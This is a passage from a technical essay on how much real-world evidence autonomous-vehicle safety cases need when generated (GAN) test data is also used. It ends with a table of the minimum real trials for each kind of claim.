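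Prior knowledge can also reduce the testing burden. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Of all the prior distributions that fit this belief, it uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method to road testing. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), enough prior confidence could make the remaining failure-free testing feasible, provided that the tests use the same software version.

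*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows how little evidence from elsewhere may count. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one setting replace only about 120 in another, even though the second setting has fewer adverse scenarios (9% instead of 14%). Generated scenes could serve as the first setting only if the team had good reason to believe that real streets are no harder than generated ones. If the generator drops rare cases, real streets are likely to be harder. A prior belief based on passes in generated scenes would have the same weakness, though it would be harder to see.

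### Primary evidence or a search tool

Some engineers would accept generated results as primary evidence once a team has qualified the generator for a stated use. Paterson and colleagues partly support this position by allowing altered images in verification. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also partly support it in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025). They give an example of formal reasoning about whether synthetic and real results agree, as a first step towards defensible claims from simulation. The stricter position is that generated data may reveal failures but never support a pass. It draws on doubts like those in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026), which lists fidelity, realism and representativeness as continuing limits on simulation data.

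The most natural argument for admitting generated tests is that the safety case otherwise has no evidence about events that nobody can stage, such as the child on the snowy motorway. But a team that cannot record such an event cannot make matched pairs of it either, so it cannot qualify the generated tests where it most needs them. Tests with a dummy on a closed, snowy track would narrow this gap. If those are impossible too, the right response may be to exclude motorways in snow from the operational design domain.

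Supporters of admitting generated data can also point out that real data are imperfect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines what a team can still conservatively claim when its driving logs are too coarse. This is a fair reason to examine real data as critically as generated data, but it does not make the two equal. A coarse log lacks detail about real events, while a generator can also produce impossible ones.

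Some people want to use generated data only to find failures, arguing that the real data needed to qualify a generator could test the system directly. The zero-failure case and the earlier limit based on total variation both show that they are right about rare failures, but the argument doesn't hold for averages. At intersections, 138 matched drives provided as much evidence as 807.

Their other argument is that people can check a failure but not a pass, and that generated data are best suited to searching for failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, support the second point. They tested a commercial self-driving truck system with two search methods, one of which trains a diffusion model to produce varied failures. Both found simulated collisions during merges and cut-ins where ordinary random simulation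 found none. The random simulation alone would have looked reassuring, which is also a reason to be cautious about passes.

The stricter rule is the better default for any claim that failures are rare, but it is too strict for claims about average performance. For those, matched pairs with enough real failures let a reviewer check how much the generated results contribute. Gottschalk and colleagues doubt direct proof but accept indirect arguments whose assumptions have been carefully tested, and matched pairs provide such a test.

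### The least real data for each claim

The numbers below are for independent trials drawn from the conditions named in the claim. Unless stated otherwise, they are for 95% confidence with no failures. A claim about rain at night needs its own trials in those conditions. For the camera surrogate, the second claim uses the conformal margin described earlier.

| Role of the GAN | Claim | Least real data |
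|---|---|---|
| Alters sensor data in operation | It hides a detectable pedestrian in at most 1% of encounters | 300 encounters, each with raw and processed images |
| Supplies training data | The trained detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians | 3,000 encounters; generated images do not count |
| Supplies test data | The system has a particular fault | One real or staged scene that shows it |
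| Supplies test data | The system misses about 5% of pedestrians, to within one point | About 1,825 encounters, or 930 matched pairs if $\rho = 0.7$ and generated scenes are plentiful |
| Supplies test data | The system misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians | 30,000 encounters, however many generated tests it passes |
| Camera surrogate | The controller is safe for every image in the verified range | None, but the claim does not cover the real vehicle |
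| Camera surrogate | A new drive has a 95% chance of staying within the measured margin of the modelled one | 19 complete drives, each with a modelled counterpart |
| Detects unusual inputs | It raises at most one false alarm an hour on average | Three hours of representative driving |
| Detects unusual inputs | It catches at least 95% of a stated kind of anomaly | 59 real examples, all caught |
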